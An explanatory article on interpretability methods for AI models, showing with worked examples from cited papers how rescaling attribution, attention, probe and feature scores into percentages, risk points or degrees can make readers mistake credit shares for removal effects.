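# How rescaling interpretability scores into percentages and physical units leads readers to misread them

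## What do interpretability methods measure, and in what units?

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model arrives at its outputs. Its methods usually produce numbers, such as how much a word in the prompt affected the output, how much attention the model gave each part of the text, or how strongly an internal signal responded. A raw score is the number that a method itself outputs. People often rescale raw scores into familiar units, such as percentages, probabilities or sums of money, before readers outside the research team see them.

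Suppose that a safety report on a model that screens messages for threats contains the (invented) sentence "this phrase accounts for 62% of the decision". A reader could take it to mean any of these things:

- Without the phrase, the model's probability of "threat" would have been 62 percentage points lower.
- In 62% of similar messages, deleting the phrase would reverse the verdict.
- Some procedure divided the credit for the output among all the phrases in the message, and this one received 62% of it.
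- While the model produced its verdict, 62% of its attention went to the phrase.
- A detector attached to the model's internals returned 0.62 at the phrase.
- An internal signal that researchers have labelled "threat" stood at 62% of the highest value they had recorded for it.

Only the first two describe what would happen if the phrase were missing. The common methods produce the other four, and neither of the first two can be inferred from any of those.

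### Probability and log-odds

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which successive layers revise. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. In the last step, the model converts the final activation into scores called logits, one for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

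Many models add up evidence in log-odds, a scale less familiar to readers than probability. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%, with no limit in either direction. Adding 2 on this scale raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises one of 0.2% only to about 1.5%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a model component that adds 2 to a logit may likewise raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They therefore prefer to compare two candidate answers by the difference between their logits. In one experiment in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), that difference averaged 3.5, which makes the favoured answer about 33 times as probable as its rival.

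### Attribution scores

An attribution score assigns one part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) some of the credit for the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution relative to a second input, the baseline. Given a model F, an input x with n parts and a baseline x′, an attribution is a list of n contributions, one per part. The baseline represents absence because, the paper argues, people who blame an outcome on a cause tacitly compare it with a situation in which the cause was missing. For a network, the baseline can be an all-black image or an all-zero vector. The paper's method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, measures how sensitive the output is to each part along the way, and accumulates the results. The contributions add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′).

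An attribution divides up the difference between a model's output and its output at a baseline, so the scores depend on which baseline is chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that multiplies two inputs. Both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns ½ to each input. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first input and 1 to the second. Both results are correct. The first input gets 0 in the second case because it already equals 1 at the baseline.

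*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction. It adds the features one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. In the multiplication example with a zero baseline, the input added second gets the whole 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each input ½, the same as integrated gradients. But for a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while averaging over orders splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

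None of these figures is a removal effect, which is the change in output when one part is removed and the rest is left unchanged. In the multiplication example, setting either input to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input has a removal effect of 1 but an attribution of ½. A reader told that an input "accounts for 50%" would be wrong to infer that half the output would remain without it.

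Some attribution methods do aim to measure the effect of removing part of the input. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes random sets of sentences from the documents in a language model's context, records the log-odds of the model's original response each time, and fits a linear formula to the results. Each sentence's weight estimates how much the log-odds of the response fall when that sentence is removed. In one of the paper's examples, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

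Even a good estimate of this kind shows only which text caused the response, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish from which text supports it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives an example in which a passage of documentation correctly states that a certain function works in an older version of the software library pandas. If the model learned the same fact in training, deleting the passage hardly changes the answer, so the passage scores near zero even though it is exactly the evidence a human checker would want.

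The raw unit of an attribution score is the unit of the output the analyst chose to explain. For a model that predicts house prices, it is dollars. For classifiers, it depends on the software. According to the SHAP library's documentation, a two-way XGBoost classifier yields scores in log-odds by default, while a scikit-learn random forest yields them in probability. An analyst can also break down the model's error instead of its prediction. The choice can change the ranking of features as well as the size of their scores. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows one model's features ranked differently in log-odds than in probability.

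### Attention weights

Current language models are transformers, networks in which each token position draws on earlier positions through components called attention heads. For position i, a head computes

output_i = Σ_j α_ij · v_j

where v_j is the value vector, the information on offer at position j, and α_ij is the attention weight. The weights are never negative and sum to one over the positions. They have no unit beyond that, so an attention weight looks like a percentage before anybody has rescaled anything.

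Attention weights measure the proportions in which one head, at one position, mixed information from other positions. A model has many heads in every layer, so a claim about "62% of the attention" needs a named head or a rule for averaging. The weights also leave out the value vectors. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measures how much that omission can matter in models that process images as well as text. Attention sinks are tokens that receive heavy attention, often despite carrying little content. In the model families whose layers can attend to the whole input, the sinks took between 29% and 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the head's output, and removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction. In Gemma-4, which has layers that attend only to a limited window, removing the sinks changed the direction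 drastically. A reader can't correct for this with a fixed discount, since the same pattern of weights can have little effect on the output in one model and a large effect in another.

### Probe outputs

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, while the model stays unchanged. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, describes a typical one. The researcher collects the layer-12 activations for texts whose sentiment is known, and fits a logistic regression that predicts "positive" or "negative" from those activations. In the paper's example, the probe is right on 92% of new texts.

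The probe's raw score, in log-odds, is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. A standard function converts it to a number between 0 and 1. That number applies to a single text, while the 92% describes the probe's performance on a whole test set, so a summary that prints only "92%" may leave readers unsure which one it is. An output of 0.62 means a 62% chance only if the probe is calibrated, that is, if the property is present in 62% of the cases that receive 0.62.

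A probe tests whether an outside classifier can extract a property from a model's activations, not whether the model uses that property. Probes can identify parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with more than 97% accuracy. Yet Joshi and colleagues recount that when Elazar and colleagues erased the information such probes rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

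### Learned-feature activations

A probe requires the researcher to decide in advance what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a learned feature, and its activation at a given token is its coefficient in the sum. Training balances a small reconstruction error against a small total of feature activations.

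The scale of a feature's activation is arbitrary. If you halve the length of the feature's direction vector and double its activation, the reconstruction stays the same, so designers fix the scale by convention. Joshi and colleagues note that even under favourable conditions, such methods cannot determine the order or scaling of the features they recover. An activation of 8 on one feature and 4 on another therefore does not mean that the first concept is twice as present.

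A feature is named separately, by a person or another AI model who studies the texts on which it is active and writes a description, such as "threats of violence". A good description can be used to predict when the feature will be active on new text. The activation measures how strongly the pattern with that label is present at a token, but not whether the label describes the pattern accurately or whether the pattern affects the output.

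### Ablation and activation patching

Attention weights, probe outputs and feature activations all come from watching a model run. Researchers have to change something inside the model to find out what it uses.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset, and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero is not a special value for the network. Both versions remove everything the component carried, including information unrelated to the question being studied.

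Activation patching is more selective because it takes the replacement activation from a run on a similar prompt. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the difference between the two answers. To test whether a component is necessary, the researcher copies in its activation from a prompt that doesn't elicit the behaviour and checks whether this disrupts the behaviour.

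Breaking a component and restoring it can give different results. If either of two components can do a job alone, breaking one has no effect, but restoring either one when both are broken repairs the behaviour. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other components made up for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed, so the measured effect of removing it was less than a third of its original contribution.

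Patching results also depend on the unit. In a factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measures how far the last token of the subject stands out, and reports a ratio of 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, each needing stronger evidence than the one before. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request.

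Association methods test whether certain activations occur together with refusal. For example, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused, and finds that a classifier can predict the label from one layer's activations. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the behaviour.

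To test whether a layer affects refusal, a researcher replaces its activations with chosen values, runs the rest of the model as usual, and compares refusal rates. A difference shows that intervening there alters refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

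A counterfactual claim concerns one case that has already happened. For example, if the model answered a particular harmful prompt, the claim might state what change in its activations would have made it refuse. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching does not reach the counterfactual level, because it doesn't specify what should stay fixed while one thing changes. The objection is strongest for claims about a concept, such as "had the model recognised the danger", and weaker for claims about an activation itself. Without random sampling, the input and weights fully determine what the network does, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation altered does show how that change would have affected the answer.

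Attention weights, probe outputs and feature activations are evidence of association, while ablation and patching are interventions. Attribution scores are harder to classify. Joshi and colleagues class them as associational, and Sarpong and Commey class most of them that way. But some attribution scores, such as ContextCite's, come from deleting sentences from the prompt and recording the model's response. Deleting sentences is an intervention, so these scores support claims about how that model responds to those deletions.

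## What happens to a score when it is turned into a percentage?

To turn a raw score into a percentage, researchers have to choose a number to divide by, a step they call normalization. The number could be the sum of all the scores, the sum of their absolute values, or the largest score. The choice can change the percentage a great deal, and every choice discards some information.

Normalization often has a good purpose. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) combines seven methods that score each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier. Among these, RISE outputs differences in probability between 0 and 1, PolyCAM can output any positive number, and SmoothGrad's scores are mostly near zero. When the raw scores are averaged, PolyCAM's dominate the result, so the methods need a common scale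 before they can be combined.

### The common formulas

In this table, s_i is the raw score of input i. "Keeps zero" means an input with a raw score of 0 still scores 0 after rescaling.

| Normalization | Formula | +5 and −4 become | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum | s_i / Σ s_j | 500%, −400% | ratios, zero | overall size; signs flip if the sum is negative |
| Divide by the sum of absolute values | abs(s_i) / Σ abs(s_j) | 56%, 44% | ratios of sizes, zero | overall size, sign |
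| Divide by the maximum | s_i / max abs(s_j) | 1, −0.8 | ratios, sign, zero | overall size |
| Min-max scaling | (s_i − min) / (max − min) | 1, 0 | order, relative spacing | overall size, ratios, sign, zero |
| Z-score | (s_i − mean) / standard deviation | 1, −1 | order, relative spacing | overall size, ratios, sign, zero |

Dividing by the sum works well for scores that all have the same sign. Dividing by the sum of absolute values lets readers compare models whose scores differ in scale. Dividing by the maximum shows how far the other inputs fall below the top one.

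Min-max scaling fits any set of scores into a fixed range, which is convenient for display, but it moves zero. If a third input with a score of 0 is added to the +5 and −4 in the table, min-max scaling gives it 0.44 and gives the input that scored −4 a 0. A reader would think that the idle input mattered and the opposing one did not. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on image models, takes absolute values before min-max scaling, which would turn +5, −4 and 0 into 1, 0.8 and 0. This discards the sign, but the paper aims to compare where in the image the methods locate relevance, and the original scale would get in the way of that comparison.

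Z-scores express each score as a distance from the average, in standard deviations. Mahlau and Nolde found them useful for combining methods, because min-max scaling uses only the lowest and highest scores and so favours methods that give many pixels high scores. But z-scores also move zero, placing it at the average score. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) objects that for several common attribution methods, zero is the estimate of "no contribution", while the average has no particular meaning. It instead divides scores by their root mean square, which leaves zero unchanged. It also advises against dividing by the maximum when comparing methods, because the largest of a set of random draws from a bell curve grows with the number of draws. The paper accepts the maximum for making a picture legible, which it treats as a separate goal from making scores comparable.

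### Contributions that cancel

If two inputs contribute +5 and −4, a model's output is 1 above its baseline, and their shares of that total are 500% and −400%. These percentages are correct, but few readers could make sense of them. They are also unstable. If the negative contribution were −4.9, they would be 5,000% and −4,900%. At −5 the total is zero and the percentages are undefined. At −6 they are −500% and 600%, so the input that raised the output has a negative share.

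Using absolute values gives 56% and 44%, which look much more reasonable but leave out the signs of the contributions. If the model simply adds up its inputs' contributions, removing the input with the 44% share would raise the output from 1 to 5 above the baseline. A reader could easily conclude that both inputs pushed the output the same way, and that removing this one would lower it by 44%.

Dropping the sign can still be the right decision. In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) measure how much models that process both images and text rely on each. They add up the absolute SHAP scores of all the text tokens, do the same for the image patches, and report each sum as a percentage of the two together. They don't need the sign because they are asking whether the model used a token, whichever way it pushed the output. Earlier tests removed the image and measured the drop in accuracy.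 If the model's answer was already wrong, accuracy could not drop, even if the model had relied heavily on the image.

The percentages let Parcalabescu and Frank compare six models on one scale. CLIP scored as balanced, LXMERT leaned towards images, and the ALBEF models leaned towards text. These results contradicted a common belief that such models all neglect the same kind of input. But two image patches that contribute +0.3 and −0.3 add 0.6 to the visual total even though they cancel out in the output, so "70% visual" would not mean that a model's output depends on the image for 70% of its value.

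Other researchers discard negative scores. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) sets negative attributions to zero and scales the rest to sum to one, on the grounds that negative attributions are unreliable. It also tests normalizations that keep the negative values, but setting them to zero worked best for its purpose. With this method, scores of +5 and −4 would become 100% and 0%, and readers could not tell from the percentages that anything had opposed the output.

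### Large and small scores that look the same

All five formulas discard the overall size of the scores. One explanation might have raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01, and another 8 and 4. Dividing by the maximum turns both pairs into 1 and 0.5, and dividing by the sum turns both into 67% and 33%. But if the scores are in log-odds and the baseline probability is 50%, the small pair raises the probability to 50.7% and the large pair to above 99.99%.

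*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) describes this problem in image explanations: dividing each explanation by its own maximum makes very different magnitudes seem equally important. The paper recommends using one divisor for a whole set of explanations, preferably the 99th percentile of all their scores, which is less sensitive to outliers than the maximum. If the pairs above are both divided by 8, the first becomes 0.0025 and 0.00125, and the second becomes 1 and 0.5.

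The loss of size matters most when somebody applies a threshold to the shares. One procedure that Trinh and colleagues test sets negative scores to zero, divides the score of each of k context passages by the total, and labels a passage as a source of the answer if its share is at least 1/k. If any score is positive, at least one passage must pass, because k shares that add up to 100% cannot all be below 1/k. The rule therefore labels at least one passage as a source even if the model answered from memory and every raw score was tiny.

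### The Shapley value under AND and OR

Normalization cannot restore a distinction missing from the raw scores. Suppose a model screens messages for two phrases, A and B. Under an AND rule, it flags a message only if both phrases are present. Under an OR rule, it flags a message if at least one is present. If a message contains both, the model outputs 1, for "threat", under either rule. How much credit should each phrase get?

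SHAP's averaging over orders comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. With n inputs there are n! possible orders of arrival, and the Shapley value of input i is:

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_orders [v(inputs before i, plus i) − v(inputs before i)]

Two phrases can arrive in only two orders. Phrase A comes either before B, when nothing else is present, or after it:

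φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

Under AND: φ_A = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½

Under OR: φ_A = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

The calculation for B is the same, so each phrase gets 50% under either rule. But if somebody deletes phrase A, the AND model stops flagging the message and the OR model still flags it. The effect of removing A is v(A, B) − v(B), which is 1 under AND and 0 under OR, and this is only one of the two changes that the Shapley value averages. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, make the general point that the effect of changing a single input is only one of the many terms averaged in that input's Shapley value.

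The mismatch grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a message contains ten phrases. If the model flags it only when all ten are present, each phrase gets 10%, and deleting any one removes the flag. If any one phrase is enough, each still gets 10%, but a person could delete nine and the message would still be flagged.

Kumar and colleagues also discuss an example from the literature on how people explain things. A species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, losing just one would have made no difference, so people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, without which they would not have grown. The Shapley formula gives the temperature 67% and each mutation 17%.

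AND and OR get the same scores because the Shapley value splits the contribution of a combination equally between the two phrases. Under AND, each phrase contributes 0 by itself and the combination contributes 1. Under OR, each phrase contributes 1 by itself and the combination contributes −1, because adding the second phrase changes nothing. Phrase A therefore gets 0 + ½ under AND and 1 − ½ under OR.

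*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) addresses the same problem for influences on temperature such as carbon dioxide and ice sheets. It distinguishes decomposition, which finds all the interaction terms, from attribution, which gives each factor one number. A decomposition of n factors has 2ⁿ terms, so ten factors have 1,024. Attribution reduces these to ten scores, from which nobody can recover the interactions.

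### Completeness

An attribution method satisfies the completeness axiom if its scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline:

Σ φ_i = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both produce scores that add up to the model's output minus its baseline output. For the Shapley value with two inputs, if A arrives before B, the two changes are v(A) − v(nothing) and v(A, B) − v(A). The v(A) terms cancel, so the changes add up to v(A, B) − v(nothing). This total is the same for every order, so averaging over the orders doesn't change it.

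The terms cancel only if v(A) is the same number both times. A language model that samples its answers at random may give different outputs for the same input, which leaves a remainder. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to language models, avoids this by storing and reusing each output. An approximation in the same paper takes less compute by sliding a window over the input, but it still violates completeness. Percentages from such a method may add up to 100, but only because someone divided the scores by their sum.

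Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that a method's accounting is somewhat comprehensive. They consider it clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. Completeness also makes percentages tempting, since there is a total, every part of it has an owner, and nothing is left over. Shapley's uniqueness proof adds to the appeal. As Sarpong and Commey set it out, only his formula satisfies completeness along with three other conditions:

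- Interchangeable inputs get equal scores.
- An input that never changes the output gets 0.
- When two models are added together, so are their scores.

None of these conditions requires a score to match what happens when an input is removed.

Readers can also easily mistake the total of the scores for the model's output. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) describe a small decision tree in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that gives a disease risk of 80 to people with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everybody else. A quarter of the reference group has both symptoms, so the average risk is 20. For a patient with both, the Shapley values divide the 60 points above the average equally, giving 30 to the fever and 30 to the cough. A summary that attributes "50% of the risk" to the cough would suggest 40 points, half of 80, instead of 30. If the patient had no cough,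 the risk would drop from 80 to 0, which is more than the 60 points the two scores add up to.

Lundberg and colleagues offer a partial remedy called interaction values, which report joint effects separately. For this tree, these values would give 20 points to the fever, 20 to the cough and 20 to the combination, so a reader could at least see that the symptoms have a joint effect.

### Lewontin's argument against shares

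The geneticist Richard Lewontin rejected shares of this kind long before anyone computed them for AI models. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), he discussed heritability, the fraction of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. Many people took a high heritability to mean that changing the environment would achieve little. Lewontin replied that a trait can be 100% heritable in a population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, since otherwise inherited disorders of metabolism could never be cured.

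Lewontin's main argument concerns causes that interact. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thought it absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and bricks. He thought it even more absurd to ask what proportion of a plant's height is due to fertilizer and what proportion to water. He concluded that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign quantities to the causes of an individual event.

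Scientists had tried to get around this with analysis of variance, which divides up the differences among individuals in a population instead of the height of one individual. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common. Suppose two genetic types respond differently to temperature. If we hold the temperature constant at a value where the types differ more than usual, the total variation can go up, even though part of it was supposedly due to temperature.

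SHAP scores also depend on the population, because they start from an average prediction. In the fever-and-cough tree, half the reference group has a cough. If 90% had one, and fevers were just as common and independent of coughs, the cough's share for the same patient would fall from 50% to 14%. The tree would be the same, and removing the cough would still lower the risk from 80 to 0.

Later philosophers have mostly accepted Lewontin's point about individual cases. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, says it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserve particular credit for one individual's trait, but allows that one of them may be responsible for more of the variation across a population. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for not clearly separating effects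 from the measurable factors behind them, but this criticism gives no way to divide the credit between fertilizer and water.

Lewontin allowed one exception. If causes add up, so that each makes the same difference regardless of the others, the shares do correspond to effects. The same holds for a linear model with independent inputs. Kumar and colleagues show that the Shapley value of an input to such a model is its coefficient times its difference from its average, β_i (x_i − E[X_i]), which is exactly how much the output would change if that input were returned to its average. A share of "50%" then does mean that returning the input to its average would remove half of the difference from the average prediction.

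### Shares as fair allocation

The best reply to Lewontin is that a share can be a fair way to divide credit or cost even if it doesn't measure an effect. Economists developed these formulas for that purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients corresponds to an established method for dividing the cost of a project among its users.

*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to electricity. A company that runs a language model processes many users' requests together, and its chips report only the total energy. At each step, a chip reads the model's weights from memory once, however many requests it is serving. For one model, a step that adds a token to each answer took 2.66 joules with one request and 9.15 joules with 256, and the energy rose almost linearly in between. At that rate, a step with eight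 similar requests takes about 2.84 joules, and dropping one of them saves only about 0.025 joules. If the company billed each user only for the energy saved by dropping their request, the eight bills would cover 0.2 joules and leave out more than 2.6. Billing by Shapley value would assign each user an eighth of the total, about 0.35 joules, which is sensible even though it is fourteen times the removal effect.

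Some ways of dividing the bill are also fairer than others. In one batch of eight, dividing the energy by token would assign 356 joules to a request with a long prompt and a short answer. Its Shapley share was 127 joules, because short answers take part in fewer steps. The shares depend on which other requests are in the batch, much as Lewontin's depend on the population. When the researchers served 32 requests in a batch of 256 instead of by themselves, the requests' shares fell to between 29% and 86% of what they had been. This is reasonable for a bill, since more users were splitting the energy used in common.

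People also seem to find equal division natural when asked to assign credit. Lundberg and colleagues showed the fever-and-cough tree to 34 online participants, who were not selected for expertise, and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. However, the researchers did not ask what would happen to the risk if the cough went away.

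Fairness also requires deciding who the parties are, and for the inputs to an AI model this choice can be arbitrary. Suppose a model needs both inputs A and B, so each gets 50%. The analyst then adds an input C that always equals B. Under the version of the Shapley value that accounts for such correlations, A's share rises to 67%, while B and C get 17% each. Kumar and colleagues use duplicates like this to show that two audits of effectively the same model can give different figures. Parcalabescu and Frank reduce a related problem by cutting images into more or fewer patches, so that the image and the text have similar numbers of parts.

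Even a fair share is a poor guide to what would happen if an input changed. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a single input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, and the only input gets 100% of the credit. Any change to x would lower the output, though someone who saw that percentage and wanted a higher output might try raising x further.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result about every method that is both complete and linear. Linear means that when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. For continuous inputs and models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, two models can have identical scores but respond in arbitrarily different ways when an input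 changes. Without further assumptions, someone who has only the scores cannot count on doing better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise the output. This is a worst-case result, but they also found in tests on eight standard datasets that the methods can fail. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly with the input changed. For the message-screening model, one extra run with phrase A deleted would be enough to tell AND from OR.

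## Do contributions in risk points, dollars or degrees measure real effects?

Many explanations give each input's contribution in the unit of the model's output. A chart might show "+7 points of risk" next to a patient's age, or "+$10,000" next to the floor area of a house. Unlike percentage shares, these figures keep the sign and size of each contribution. But SHAP and integrated gradients do not compute them by changing that one input and measuring the difference, although the figures look as if they were produced that way.

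Contributions get their unit from completeness, the property that they add up to the output minus the baseline output. If the output is in dollars, each contribution must be in dollars too. Integrated gradients multiplies an input's distance from the baseline by the model's average sensitivity to that input along the way. For age, it multiplies years by risk points per year, and the years cancel, leaving risk points. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses SHAP to explain predictions of complications in surgery, adds up the contributions within each signal because averaging them would have put them on a different scale from the model's output.

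In ordinary speech, "the garage added $10,000 to the price" means the house would have sold for $10,000 less without the garage. Readers likewise take "+7 points" on a chart to mean the risk would be 7 points lower if the input were different.

### Removal effects that add up to 108 points

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) computed both kinds of figure for the same patients in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They used QCancer, which estimates a person's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. One of their fictitious patients is a 65-year-old woman who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and has indigestion, difficulty swallowing and a poor appetite. QCancer estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. The baseline is a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke.

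A method called Occlusion-1 replaces one of the patient's values with the baseline value, leaves the others alone and records the change in predicted risk, which is a removal effect. The third column of the table shows the effects that users saw, and the last column shows 31.9% minus each effect.

| Patient's value | Baseline value | Effect on predicted risk (points) | Risk with the baseline value |
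|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | none | +30.8 | 1.1% |
| Age 65 | 40 | +28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | none | +22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoker | non-smoker | +17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | none | +11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index 30.6 | 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

Each effect is correct, but they add up to about 108 points, more than three times the total risk of 31.9%, because the factors reinforce one another. Difficulty swallowing, for example, adds much more risk for a 65-year-old heavy smoker than for a healthy woman of 40. So removing any one factor also removes much of what the others were adding. The effects of difficulty swallowing and age alone add up to 59.5 points, but changing both can't lower the risk by more than 31.9 points.

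The SHAP chart of the same case also shows the same six features as percentages against the same baseline. Difficulty swallowing is again at the top, and body mass index is again the only feature that lowers the risk. But SHAP values have to add up to the difference between this patient's risk and the healthy woman's, which is less than 31.9 points, so the bars must be much smaller overall.

We can roughly estimate how much smaller by assuming that each factor multiplies the odds of cancer by a fixed amount, as in a simple logistic regression. The removal effects then imply that the healthy woman's risk is about 0.004%. Adding difficulty swallowing alone raises her risk by less than 0.2 points, while adding it after the other five factors raises it by 30.8 points. SHAP averages the increase over every order in which the factors can be added, which gives between 9 and 10 points. A reader who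 subtracts that from 31.9% would expect a risk of about 22% without the symptom, but QCancer would give 1.1%.

Rago and colleagues could tell users exactly what an Occlusion-1 percentage meant, but they described the SHAP percentage as "an indicative importance only", aggregated over combinations of the other features' values. They also wrote out the Occlusion-1 results as sentences. They didn't do this for SHAP because they couldn't see how to write sentences that were both faithful to the method and manageable for a reader.

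### Log-odds and probability

The same step in log-odds changes risk by different amounts depending on the starting risk. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a risk of 4.7% by about 7 percentage points, to 11.9%, but raises a risk of 50% by about 23 points, to 73.1%.

With several inputs, the starting point for each one depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose the log-odds start at −3 and two inputs add 1.5 each. Whichever is added first raises the risk from 4.7% to 18.2%, and the other then raises it to 50%. The inputs have equal effects in log-odds, but one appears to add 13.5 points and the other 31.8. SHAP would average the two orders and give each input about 23 points, which matches neither step.

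The conversion can also change which input looks most important, as it did for the tree-based model in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. The paper describes this as an expected result of the curved relationship between the two scales. It still describes the probability version as useful, because non-technical collaborators often find it easier to understand.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, worked out mathematically how SHAP values in log-odds differ from those in probability for models with two independent inputs. Suppose a logistic regression computes log-odds of 1 + x₁ + x₂, where both inputs average 0 and have standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively. For somebody who is average on both inputs, the SHAP values in log-odds are both 0. In probability, the formulas give the same person about +7 percentage points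 for x₁ and +2 for x₂.

The 7 points come from a reduction in uncertainty. The model gives this person a probability of about 73%, but its average prediction across the population is about 64%, because very low inputs reduce the probability by more than very high inputs can raise it. Learning that x₁ is average rules out extreme values of x₁, which raises the expected probability. Moving x₁ to its average would not lower this person's risk by 7 points, since it is already there.

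Kumar and Chandran found that the sign of a contribution can also change depending on whether the same model's output is expressed as log-odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision. When a bank explains its decisions to accept or reject, the contributions jump at the cut-off, so two applicants with nearly identical records can receive quite different explanations.

### Degrees Celsius and the choice of baseline

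The baseline matters as much as the scale, even in a linear model, where an input's contribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline.

*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) tested this on a climate problem where the contributions are in degrees. The researchers trained a neural network on simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. The network receives a map of one year's surface air temperatures at 10,512 points and estimates the global average temperature without that year's natural fluctuations. For a simulated map of 2022, it predicted 15.4 °C. The researchers then explained this prediction against four baselines.

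| Baseline map | Network's output for it | Contributions add up to | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | a broad band from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
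| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, so the disagreement comes from the baseline rather than the method. The first map explains why the planet is warmer than freezing point, and the second explains why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century. The Himalayas matter a lot in the second map and little in the first. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that some methods use a zero baseline by construction, often without the user knowing.

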